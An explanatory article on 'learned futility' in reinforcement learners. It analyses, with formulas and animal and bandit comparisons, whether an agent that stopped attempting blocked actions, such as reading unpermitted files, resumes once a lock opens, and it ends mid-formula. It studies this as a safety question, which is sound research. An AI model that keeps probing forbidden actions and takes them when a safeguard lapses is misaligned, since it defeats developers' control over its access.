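# Learned futility in reinforcement learners as a fragile safety mechanism

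## What it means for an agent to learn that an action is useless

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually becomes more likely to take actions that earn more reward. Developers have used the method to build game players and robot controllers, and they now use it to train large language models.

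If an action never earns a reinforcement learner any reward while other actions do, the agent takes it less and less, and eventually hardly ever. Learned futility is avoidance that an agent acquires because its attempts at an action brought no reward, not because anyone punished the attempts or judged them wrong. This avoidance has some appeal as a safety measure. Suppose an agent tried during training to read files it had no permission to read, failed every time, and stopped trying. Its developers might be glad to leave it there. But the agent stopped because the attempts failed, and a software update or a careless administrator can later make them succeed. Whether the avoidance would outlast such a change depends a good deal on the kind of agent.

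### How a reinforcement learner works

Researchers usually describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines this in the standard way, as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. The paper's environments are grids of at most ten cells by ten, on which the agent moves left, right, up or down. Walking into a wall is a clear example of a useless action. The agent is free to try it, but doing so leaves the agent where it was and wastes a step.

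The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy by changing the network's weights, the numbers inside it.

Many agents also keep value estimates, which are predictions of how much reward an action will lead to. In the simplest case, where every choice pays off at once, the agent corrects its estimate Q(a) for an action a after each try:

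Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (R − Q(a))

R is the reward the agent just received. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward R. In longer tasks, the agent replaces R with the reward plus its estimate of future reward. A simple agent like this updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. If a low estimate makes it stop taking the action, it gets no new evidence to correct the estimate.

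Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. In a basic version each action has a preference H(a), and the agent picks action a with probability

π(a) = e^H(a) / (sum of e^H(b) over all actions b)

After taking action A and receiving R, the agent changes its preferences as follows, with R̄ standing for its average reward so far:

H(A) ← H(A) + α × (R − R̄) × (1 − π(A))

H(b) ← H(b) − α × (R − R̄) × π(b), for every other action b

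Because of the term R̄, a reward counts only in comparison with what the agent usually gets. A reward of zero changes nothing if the agent always gets zero, but it lowers the agent's preference for the action if the agent usually gets more. When an action earns more than the average, the agent's preference for every other action falls, even though it did not take those actions that time. Under this formula, an action's probability never reaches exactly zero, but it can come so close that the agent never tries the action during a test of any practical length.

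Exploration means trying actions that the agent does not currently rate as best. The crudest method is to pick an action at random a small fraction of the time. Policy gradient agents explore as long as less favoured actions keep some probability of being chosen, and developers often add a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Exploration lowers reward in the short run, so developers often reduce it as training goes on.

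After training, developers may let the agent keep learning as it acts, or they may freeze it, so that it still acts but its weights no longer change. A frozen agent can still respond to past events if its policy takes in some record of them, as a language model does when it reads the earlier part of a conversation. It can therefore behave quite differently from a frozen agent without a memory.

### The locked door

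For example, an agent in a hallway might choose in each episode (one run from start to finish) between trying a door and taking a detour that always ends in a reward of 0.5. A reward of 1 lies behind the door, but the door is locked throughout training, so trying it ends the episode with no reward. After many thousands of episodes, somebody unlocks the door. It looks exactly as it did before, and the agent isn't told about the change.

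Up to that moment the detour is the right choice, and a well-trained agent takes it almost every time. From then on, the agent misses half the available reward on every pass because it still takes the detour. This is the kind of environment change that matters for learned futility, because an action that used to fail can now succeed.

If the detour also gave no reward, every training episode would end with zero reward, whichever way the agent turned. R − R̄ would always be zero, so the policy gradient formula would never change the policy, and the agent would keep rattling the handle at its initial rate. An agent of this kind comes to avoid the door only because something else gives more reward, or because each attempt takes time or effort.

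### Five things that look the same from the hallway

An observer who sees an agent walk past a locked door cannot tell why it does so. Learned futility is one of at least six possible explanations, and under the others the agent would behave differently once the door is unlocked. For each explanation, the table shows what happens if someone forces the agent to try the door once after it is unlocked, and what happens if the agent gets reliable news that the door now opens onto a reward of 1.

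| Why the agent passes the door | One forced attempt | Reliable news |
|---|---|---|
| Learned futility | The door opens and pays 1. An agent that still learns begins to shift toward it. | An agent that can use the news goes through. |
| Punishment: touching the handle cost 1 in training and still does | The door opens, but the net gain is 0, less than the detour pays. | The agent keeps to the detour, correctly, for as long as the penalty stands. |
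| Lack of skill: the handle needs movements the agent never mastered | The attempt fails. | The agent may try, and fails until it has practised. |
| Never having tried | The door opens and pays 1, with no history of failure to outweigh. | The agent goes through. |
| Physical prevention | No attempt can take place while the block stays. | Nothing changes until someone removes the block. |
| Refusal on principle: training or design ruled the door out whatever it pays | The door opens. The agent still declines next time, unless further reward training wears the refusal down. | The agent still declines. |

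Some of these distinctions are less clear than a table suggests, especially the one between futility and punishment. In the policy gradient formula, a reward of 0 to an agent that averages 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of −0.5 to an agent that averages 0. The policy therefore need not record whether an action was useless or harmful, and someone who inspected only its action probabilities could not tell which it was. The difference lies in what the environment would do on the next attempt. If the penalty and the lock were removed together, avoidance learned from punishment would behave just like learned futility, though the agent's estimate of the action's value might have to recover from a lower point. In the grids that Leike and colleagues built, even bumping into a wall is penalized, because every step reduces the agent's reward by 1.

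An agent that has learned that an action is futile also tends to lack skill. If it has never got through a door, it hasn't practiced what lies beyond, so it may need more training even after it starts using the handle. An experimenter can distinguish learned futility from lack of skill by starting some episodes beyond the door, or by forcing attempts and counting how many succeed.

"Never having tried" an action is ambiguous for a neural network, because what it learns in one place affects what it does in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Craftax and MiniHack, two game environments with many actions that work only in particular spots. The paper separates invalid actions, which cannot accomplish anything in the current state, from valid actions that are merely worse than the alternatives.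 Trying to open a door where there is none is invalid. Each such failure lowers the probability of the open-door action, and because the same weights are used in every location, the reduction spreads to locations the agent has not reached yet. The agent can reach its first real door with the action already suppressed. It has never tried that door, but it has tried the action and failed many times. In these environments, the action's usefulness varies by location and doesn't change over time as it would if a locked door were later unlocked, so the result is relevant to the locked door but doesn't test it.

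Physical prevention, as the table uses the term, stops an attempt from happening at all, whereas a lock only stops it from succeeding. Software can prevent attempts with an action mask, which removes forbidden or impossible actions before the agent chooses. Zabounidis and colleagues note that a masked action has zero probability and contributes nothing to the learning update. Masking therefore does not teach the agent that the action fails, and an agent that loses its mask may readily try the action.

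Refusal on principle also differs from futility in scope. Suppose the hallway also has an unlocked window into the same room. An agent that learned only that the handle does nothing has no reason to ignore the window, while an agent trained not to enter the room should leave the window alone too, if the training worked as intended.

A frozen agent without memory has the same weights and receives the same input after the unlocking, so it walks past at the same rate as before, whichever of the six reasons applies. Distinguishing between the reasons requires an intervention, such as forcing an attempt, giving the agent new information or providing a second way in.

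### Three things to measure

"Does the agent still avoid the door?" is really several questions, and a single agent can score very differently on them.

The retry rate is the probability that the agent attempts the avoided action at a given opportunity. If the agent is frozen and memoryless, and the door looks the same after it is unlocked, the retry rate just after unlocking must equal the rate just before. An experiment is therefore needed only to measure how low training drove the rate. Measuring a low rate accurately takes many trials. An agent that ignores the door 1,000 times in a row could still have a retry rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If unlocking changes what the agent observes, for instance because the door now stands ajar, the old rate doesn't determine the new one, because the network has to generalise to an input it may never have met in training.

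Recovery time, which applies only to agents that keep learning, is the amount of further experience an agent needs after the change before it uses the door regularly. It includes the wait for the first attempt, which depends on the retry rate, and the time needed to learn from success, which depends on the step size and on how readily the network still changes. An agent may recover slowly because it almost never tries the door or because it learns little from trying it, so a good experiment reports the two parts separately.

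The remaining measure is how the agent responds to information. Someone may tell the agent that the door is open, or the agent may work it out from a click of the lock or from seeing another agent come through. Some purely trial-and-error learners cannot use such evidence. A language-model agent might ordinarily have a retry rate near zero but still walk through the door after reading a one-line maintenance notice, with no change to its weights.

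### Learned helplessness in animals

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) describes a version of this problem in 24 dogs, divided into three groups of eight. One group received 64 electric shocks in a harness and could end each shock by pressing a panel with the head. A second, "yoked" group received shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks in the harness. A day later, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, a two-part chamber in which jumping a barrier ended or avoided the shock. The yoked dogs failed to escape on an average of 7.25 trials, compared with 2.63 for the dogs whose panel had worked and 2.25 for the untreated dogs. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials, and five of those six failed on every trial when retested a week later.

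The yoked design separates futility from punishment. A dog that happened to move just as a shock began might learn that moving hurts, but this could happen equally in both shocked groups, and only the group without control became passive. Seligman and Maier also saw yoked dogs jump the barrier, end the shock, and then sit through the next one, so a single success did not reliably restore the behaviour. Earlier experience of control did protect the dogs, since those that had first learned to escape in the shuttle box kept escaping there even after a session of inescapable shock. In a later paper, *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer got passive dogs to escape again by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock. The obvious counterpart for a reinforcement learner is forced exploration.

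In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed the original explanation, which was that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. They concluded that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged distress and that control is what the animal learns. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) lays out the evidence, most of it from rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in a part of the brainstem, and this activation produces the passivity by itself. Activating the cells with drugs, without any shock, has the same behavioural effects. When the animal does have control, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect it and reduce the brainstem response.

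This revision weakens the analogy with machines, because the machine fits the original theory better than the dogs do. The locked-door agent has no distress response to fall back on. It avoids the door because of its record of attempts and outcomes, which is what Seligman and Maier first supposed about the dogs. The agent also stays active by taking the detour, whereas the dogs had no better option than to endure the shock. Someone looking for a passive machine would therefore not notice that this one had learned the door was useless.

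The other big difference is that animals tend to recover with time. Baratta and colleagues report that the interference with escape typically lasted only two to three days, which the original theory had trouble explaining. The dogs that still failed after a week had also been through a failed session in the shuttle box, which may have prolonged the effect. Zebrafish larvae give up far more briefly. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) held larvae in place and projected a moving pattern beneath them, so that swimming normally seemed to carry the fish forward. When the experimenters cut the link between swimming and the picture, the larvae first struggled harder and then stopped swimming for tens of seconds. A chemical signal from non-neuronal brain cells helped to bring on the pause. A frozen network has no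 such signal to wear off, so it retries at the same rate after a year in storage as on the first day. An agent that keeps learning changes through new experience, but it does not recover merely because time passes.

Animal research on extinction covers a slightly different case, in which a behaviour that used to be rewarded no longer is. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) describes it as widely accepted that older theories were wrong to assume extinction erases what the animal had learned. According to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, extinction adds an inhibition tied to the context in which the animal learned it. The old response can therefore return when the context changes, an effect known as renewal. It can also return after a break, which Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity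 of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, call spontaneous recovery, or when a newer behaviour that had replaced it becomes less rewarding, which they call resurgence. In the hallway, the condition for resurgence would correspond to the detour closing. A frozen agent would keep walking into the dead end, while a policy gradient learner would shift a little probability back toward the door each time the detour went worse than expected.

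The locked-door agent was never rewarded for opening that door, so strictly speaking it has no habit to recover. The comparison with animals fits better when an agent already has the skill before reward training begins. A language model, for example, has already learned a great deal about doors, keys and passwords from text, and reward training in which every attempt fails might suppress that knowledge without removing it. The results from rats and dogs make this worth testing in networks, but they cannot replace that test, because networks lack the machinery that produces renewal in animals and may or may not have a mechanism with the same effect.

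## What theory says about retrying an action that never worked

The locked door example is simple enough to work out by hand. The rewards are the same as before: 0.5 for the detour, 0 for a locked door and 1 for an open door. Whether and how quickly a learner recovers once somebody unlocks the door depends heavily on its learning rule. Some learners recover within a few hundred visits, some need about as many visits as their whole training took, and some never recover.

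### A learner that keeps value estimates

In a simple example, an agent has five actions: the door, the detour and three others that give no reward. Training has left its estimated value for the door at 0. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the five at random, so it tries the door on about 1 visit in 100, whether or not the door has ever opened.

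After the door is unlocked, every try earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each success moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance toward 1, so after n successes it is 1 − 0.9^n. The estimate is 0.469 after six successes and 0.522 after seven, which is enough to beat the detour. From then on the agent takes the door almost every time. At one try per 100 visits, seven successes take about 700 visits, though chance varies this widely, from roughly 330 to 1,200 in nine cases out of ten. About 100 of those 700 visits pass before the first attempt, and the rest pass before the agent completes the other six.

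The length of training makes no difference for this learner, because its estimate was 0 after a thousand failures and would still be 0 after a billion. If the failures had been punished, they would take longer to unlearn. From a starting estimate of −1, the agent needs 14 successes, or about 1,400 visits. Training length does matter for an agent that averages all its past rewards equally instead of using a fixed step size. After 1,000 failures it needs more than 1,000 successes, which takes over 100,000 visits at the same retry rate.

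If the developers turn exploration off, the agent never tries the door again and never recovers. Its avoidance can still be very easy to reverse. Suppose the agent never explored, but began with an optimistic estimate of 1 for the door and a correct estimate for the detour. Seven failures would lower the door's estimate to 0.478, just below the detour's, and it would stay there because the agent would stop trying the door. One forced success would raise it to 0.530, and the agent would use the door from then on. Someone who measured only the retry rate would get zero and could not tell that one accidental success would end the avoidance.

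### A learner that adjusts its probabilities

Policy gradient learners behave quite differently, because the same quantity controls how often they try the door and how much they learn about it. For a softmax policy, the kind that turns preferences into probabilities by the formula in the previous section, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average effect of one update as

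H(a) ← H(a) + α × π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

where r(a) is the expected reward of action a. The factor π(a) is the action's own probability. An action that the agent almost never takes hardly changes its preference, however good it has become.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, the door and the detour, and takes the door with probability p. Once the door is open, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.5p. Each visit raises the door's preference by α × p × (1 − p)/2 and lowers the detour's by the same amount, so while p is small, each visit multiplies it by about 1 + αp. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the first doubling of p takes about 5,000 visits, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250. The whole recovery takes about twice as long as the first doubling, or 1/(αp) visits, where p is the starting probability. The table gives the times with α = 0.1.

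| Door's probability at the unlocking | Average wait for the first attempt | Visits until the door is as likely as the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000,000 |

Recovery time is thus roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability of choosing the door. The wait for the first attempt makes up only about a tenth of that time, because one success raises the odds of choosing the door by about 10 per cent. An agent that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about 80 successes to recover.

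Mei, Xiao and colleagues found the same law in a more general setting in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. They gave one action a higher reward than all the others, started the policy with a low probability p of choosing it, and measured how long the learner took to achieve the first tenth of the possible improvement. On a logarithmic plot the slope approached −1, so dividing the starting probability by ten made the wait about ten times longer. They also proved that for any step size up to 1, there are starting policies from which the learner cannot escape before a time C/(Δ × p), where Δ is the advantage of the best action over the next best and C is a constant. The environments in these results never change, and the learner starts with a bad policy instead of acquiring it through earlier training. But the law carries over to a learner whose door has just been unlocked, because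 it is in the same position as a learner that starts with that policy.

### Why suppression slows itself

The factor π(a) also slows the agent's learning to avoid the door. While the door is locked, each failure makes the agent less likely to try it again, so failures become rarer and the probability falls more slowly. In the two-action hallway, the arithmetic exactly mirrors that of recovery. Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 1,100 visits to the hallway with the door locked before its probability of trying the door falls to 1 in 100, about 10,100 to reach 1 in 1,000, and ten million to reach 1 in a million.

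By symmetry, an agent that spent N visits learning that the door was useless needs about N more to return to even odds in this case. This holds because opening the door gains 0.5 over the detour, the same amount the agent used to lose by trying it. If the open door gave a reward of 5.5 instead, the gain would be ten times the old loss and recovery would take about a tenth as long.

The agent also never stops retrying completely. After t visits its retry rate is about 10/t, so the total number of attempts keeps growing with the logarithm of t. The agent retries the action about 23 times between visits 10,000 and 100,000, and about 23 more times before visit 1,000,000. A developer who relied on unrewarded failure alone to make an action's rate negligible would have to train the agent for a very long time.

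*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) uses an environment in its proof where the best action in some states looks inferior at first, because its payoff depends on choices elsewhere that the agent has not yet learned to make. During this stage, the agent's preference for the action falls like the logarithm of 1/√t, as its preference for the door does in the hallway. By the time those other choices improve and the action pays off, the agent has spent a long time learning to ignore it.

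### How worse options deepen the trap

With more than two actions, the agent can at first move further away from a door that has just opened. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Suppose the hallway has a third option, wandering off, which pays nothing. Wandering off lowers the agent's average reward, which makes the detour look better by comparison. Because the agent almost always takes the detour, its preference for the detour responds at almost full strength, while its preference for the door responds at a tiny fraction of that.

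The 2020 convergence paper gives a numerical condition for this with three actions. With the hallway's rewards, an agent that nearly always takes the detour becomes more likely to take the open door only if the door is at least half as likely as wandering off. Below that ratio, the door's probability falls for a while. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent, the learner first drifts to the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Swapping the first two probabilities makes it converge quickly.

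The remedy Mei and Osband propose multiplies each part of the update by a weight that depends on how much better or worse than average the action did and on how surprising it was for the agent to take it. This nearly eliminates updates from rare failures but keeps most of the update from rare successes, which removes the self-trapping. Mei and Osband describe the resulting escape time as logarithmic in how far the favoured action outweighs the best one. However, their bound also has a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the combined probability of all actions except the favoured one. In the two-action hallway, ε is p, the probability of choosing the door, so the bound still grows at least as fast as 1/p. No reweighting could shorten the wait for the first attempt, because an agent that learns only from its own attempts has nothing to reweight until it makes one.

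All of this assumes that the learner's preferences in one situation don't affect its preferences in another, as they can when network weights are shared. Mei and Osband constructed an example with shared weights in which their method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. In an image-classification task with a small network, however, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard method.

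### Keeping the probability up

In the locked hallway, an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out probabilities, stops the door's probability from falling below a floor. If the bonus has weight w, that floor is 1/(1 + e^(0.5/w)). With a weight of 0.1, the agent keeps trying the door about once in 150 visits for as long as training lasts, and with a weight of 0.05, about once in 22,000. Halving the bonus makes attempts nearly 150 times rarer, so a developer who turns it down late in training can greatly change the agent's retry rate without meaning to. Mei and colleagues proved in their convergence paper that a softmax learner with the bonus approaches the policy it settles on at an exponential rate, much faster than without it, though the constants still depend on how small the probabilities get along the way.

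Experiments give less reason for confidence in the entropy bonus. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) trained agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and swapped the effects of the left and right actions halfway through 200,000 steps. With the settings that had performed best before the swap, the ordinary method did not recover afterwards. Adding an entropy bonus did not seem to help. The ordinary method also did worse than their alternative on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, but by less. These experiments are relevant to learned futility but don't test it directly, because the actions that became useful had been bad choices before the swap, not impossible ones.

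Their alternative was to change only the preference for the action the agent had just taken, in proportion to R − R̄, the reward minus the expected reward. When the car's learned actions suddenly began to fail, rewards fell far below expectation. The agent lowered its preference for those actions, its action probabilities became more even, and it found the new solution.

That would not help in the hallway, because after somebody unlocks the door, the detour still gives exactly the 0.5 reward the agent expects. R − R̄ is therefore zero, and nothing pushes the agent to look elsewhere. It would have a reason to explore if the detour had failed. Random noise in the detour's reward might eventually move the agent away from it. In a separate test with three options, Garg and colleagues started the policy with almost all its probability on a worthless one. Their method moved away from that option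 when the rewards were noisy but failed to when they were not.

### A planner with an old map

Dyna agents, which Richard Sutton introduced, plan using a model of their environment that records what each action led to in each place. Between real steps, they simulate steps with the model and update their value estimates as if the simulated steps had really happened.

A well-known maze experiment shows how an outdated model can keep an agent from finding a new opportunity. At first, the shortest path to the goal leads around the left end of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shorter path at the right end and leave the old path alone. The basic Dyna-Q agent never switched to the shortcut in the remaining steps. Its model still recorded the right end as blocked, so further planning kept showing no benefit in going there. The agent sometimes took random steps, but finding the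 shortcut required many in a row toward it. In a companion maze, the experimenters blocked the path the agent was using and opened a longer one elsewhere. The agent repeatedly ran into the barrier, corrected its model, and found the new path.

Dyna-Q+, which did find the shortcut, adds a reward bonus that grows the longer an action goes untried. If the agent last tried an action τ steps ago, it plans as though the action's reward were κ√τ higher than the model predicts, where κ is a small constant that the developer chooses.

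In the hallway, the bonus forces a retry once κ√τ exceeds the gap in value between the detour and the door, which happens at τ = (gap/κ)². With a gap of 0.5, that takes 250,000 steps if κ = 0.001 but only 2,500 if κ = 0.01. If the door is still locked, the attempt resets the clock, and the agent tries again after the same number of steps. If the door has opened, a single success may be enough, since the agent can replay it many times in planning. Dyna-Q+ keeps retrying at this interval, unlike the policy gradient learner, whose attempts become ever rarer. A developer therefore can't rely on it to leave the door alone for longer than that.

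Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* gave such bonuses a statistical basis. Their agent explicitly models its uncertainty about the world and uses it to guide exploration. They compared it with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers. Such an agent should retry doors according to its estimate of how likely they are to have changed, which is sensible if the only aim is to collect reward.

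### What it costs to stay alert

An agent that rarely tries bad options does well while nothing changes, but it is slow to notice when one of them improves. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. When the average rewards never change, good algorithms keep their regret over T choices down to the order of log T, which requires trying inferior options very seldom. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that no algorithm this good can guarantee regret below the order of T/log T if the rewards may change abruptly.

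This is because an agent in the hallway that makes only about log T attempts in T visits must leave gaps of around T/log T visits between them, and the door may open at the start of such a gap. Over a million choices, T/log T is about 72,000. No algorithm can guarantee a figure below the order of √T, which here is 1,000, though both figures leave out constant factors. The policy gradient learner makes 23 attempts for every tenfold increase in visits, so it clearly belongs with the algorithms specialized for unchanging problems.

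Garivier and Moulines analysed two algorithms that come close to the √T limit by forgetting. One gives old rewards less and less weight, and the other uses only a fixed number of recent choices. Once the old failures have little weight or are no longer counted, the agent's estimate for the door becomes uncertain again, so it tries the door. Both algorithms continue to lose reward on failed attempts as long as the door stays locked.

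### Giving up as the best policy

Failure to return to the door, which has so far looked like a defect of the learning rule, can also be the correct decision for an agent that makes perfect use of its evidence. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each of a few possible prices. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth, and may settle permanently on the worse price. Trying the other price costs money now, and after some disappointing results the seller can no longer expect the information to earn that money back.

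Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that closely matches the locked door. One action, like the detour, always pays 0.5. The other, like the door, pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 1 in 2 chance that the second action will ever pay, including a 1 in 4 chance that it pays from the start. It discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step. On a scale where receiving 0.5 for ever is worth 0.5, trying the door at once and going back to the detour if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should try the door.

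Now suppose the agent tries the door at step 100 and fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the door will ever open drops to 1 in 103. Another attempt would be worth at most 0.455, less than the detour, so the agent should never try again. Its belief then stays at 1 in 103, because the detour provides no evidence about the door. If somebody unlocks the door at step 101, the agent will never find out, even though its reasoning is correct.

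How soon the agent gives up depends on its patience. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up once it has failed at step 9 or later, while one that discounts by only 0.1 per cent per step keeps retrying until it has failed at about step 1,000. The agent's beliefs about locks matter even more. The agent in the example thinks it quite likely that the door will stay shut for ever. If it believed instead that a locked door has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening at every step, it would never give up for good, because about 100 steps after any failure, one more attempt would be better than never trying again. An ideal reasoner's avoidance therefore lasts only as long as its belief that the obstacle is permanent, and anything that changes that belief can end the avoidance at once.

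Ordinary learners can also give up on a good option through bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that apparent risk aversion or resistance to change in people and organisations can come simply from repeating what has worked. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that learners discover when they have overrated an option because they keep choosing it, but never discover that they have underrated one they avoid. Denrell showed that a more general form of this bias remains even when learners only sample the option less instead of avoiding it entirely.

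The value learner without exploration is an extreme case. Suppose the door is unlocked but sticks 40 per cent of the time, so that trying it yields an average reward of 0.6, more than the detour. Even if the agent starts with the correct estimate of 0.6, two failures in a row lower it to 0.486, and the agent takes the detour from then on. The chance of this happening on the first two visits is 16 per cent. Early successes only delay the switch. The agent always ends up avoiding the better option, because seven failures in a row are enough from any starting estimate and such a run is certain to come eventually.

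An agent's avoidance of an action may not be a reliable safety property, because the agent may have stopped trying an action that worked all along. If so, its next attempt could succeed without any change to the environment.

### Guaranteed adaptation against guaranteed avoidance

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to an agent that is guaranteed never to miss an opportunity permanently. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible from its current position. This is a fairly weak requirement because the agent is judged only against what it can still achieve. An agent that has fallen into a pit it cannot leave, for example, only has to do as well as possible inside it.

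Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which they call No Heaven: no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. An agent that had secured such reward could stop exploring, since it would have nothing left to gain. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the word they use because an agent in the real world that could not destroy itself even if it tried would have lost much of its capacity to act.

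The proof relies on a "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent keeps walking past the door in the hallway, but tries it only n times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the first except that attempt number n + 1 opens the door onto maximal reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes that attempt in the second one either, and it misses the best possible outcome every time it passes the door. That contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must try the door infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to every other computable course of action in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If one of these actions has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

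Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for agents that need to be near-optimal only on average over time. Their theorems cover the agents that researchers had designed to meet such guarantees. One of these agents repeatedly picks a possible world at random, in proportion to how likely it considers each one, and acts for a while as if that world were real. The theorems do not apply to the Bayesian agent that gives up on the door, because it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable, since further exploration may not be worth the risk.

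For a developer, the important event may be something other than destruction, such as the agent opening a file it should leave alone. The lemma then implies that an agent certain to adapt whenever an action starts to work must keep testing that action forever. If the opportunities continue and each carries some minimum chance of success, the agent will eventually succeed. An agent certain to stop testing the action will fail to notice when it starts to work in at least one environment. A developer who wants an agent to notice every new opportunity except the forbidden ones therefore needs something besides a record of failed attempts to tell the two apart.

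There are good reasons to be cautious about drawing practical conclusions from this theorem. Its guarantee covers every computable environment, including implausible ones in which the thousandth tug at a locked door brings unlimited reward, and hardly anyone needs an agent that prepares for those. A developer who is confident that certain locks will never open can let the agent stop trying them, though the decision to stop then rests on the developer's confidence instead of the agent's learning. The theorem also sets no schedule for the attempts, which may become so rare that none occurs within the life of any actual machine. And an agent without the guarantee may retry just as persistently. The policy gradient learner never stops trying the door, even though nobody can promise that it will adapt in other environments.

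Only two learners in this section stay away from the locked door for ever: the value learner with no exploration and the Bayesian agent that has concluded the door isn't worth another attempt. Both would keep avoiding the door even if it were unlocked. The other learners avoid it less reliably but adapt faster if it opens. The developer partly controls this tradeoff through the exploration rate, the entropy bonus or κ, often without thinking of it as a safety setting.

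Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor, possibly a human, do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, acts on what it knows most of the time but sometimes hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the hallway, Mentee would learn that the door had opened if the mentor tried it while in control, but it would get no such evidence from a mentor who never touched the door. A mentor who tried every handle would provide the evidence but might cause damage in the process.

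## Small agents whose blocked actions later become possible

The locked-door arithmetic treats each situation separately, but in a neural network with shared weights, failures in one situation also suppress the action in others. Zabounidis and colleagues analyzed this suppression mathematically and measured it in Craftax and MiniHack. Although the rules of these games never change, the experiments are the closest direct evidence on whether a trained agent returns to an action that used to fail.

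### How failures spread to places the agent has never been

Their simplest example is a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The agent has n actions, one of which, "descend", does nothing except on the staircase. At first, it chooses all n equally often. Moving right leads toward the reward, so training makes that action more likely everywhere in the corridor and descending less likely. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, it hardly ever tries to descend.

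The network turns each situation s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features. In the simplified network that Zabounidis and colleagues analysed, every action a has its own list of weights w_a. The agent's preference for the action is the dot product φ(s) · w_a, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. On average, an update in a situation where the action fails changes w_a by

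−η × c(s) × φ(s)

Here η is the step size, and c(s) is the action's probability multiplied by the amount by which it does worse than the agent's average. The same weights determine the agent's preference on the staircase, s*, so there the preference changes by

−η × c(s) × φ(s*) · φ(s)

The more the corridor and the staircase resemble each other in the network's features, the more of the loss carries over.

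Let K_T be the sum of these losses over the T updates before the agent first reaches the staircase. The theorem then limits the probability of descending there:

π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

The theorem requires that in every place the agent has visited, the action is worse than the best valid action by some margin. The action doesn't have to be penalized, because doing nothing is worse than making progress. The theorem also requires that the features of the new place overlap with those of the visited places, so that their average dot product is positive. Zabounidis and colleagues checked for this overlap in their networks by comparing the features of places where an action worked with those of places where it didn't, and report correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 during training.

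They describe the resulting decay as exponential in training steps, but the bound alone doesn't establish that. Each update's contribution to K_T depends on the action's probability through c(s), so the contributions shrink as the agent tries the action less. If the network represents the whole corridor the same way and every failure carries the same penalty, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, as it does at the locked door. Doubling the length of training then adds only about 0.69 to K_T, which halves the bound. If the dot product between staircase and corridor is half as large, doubling the training divides the bound by only about 1.4.

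An entropy bonus with weight β stops the decline at a floor of at least

e^(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

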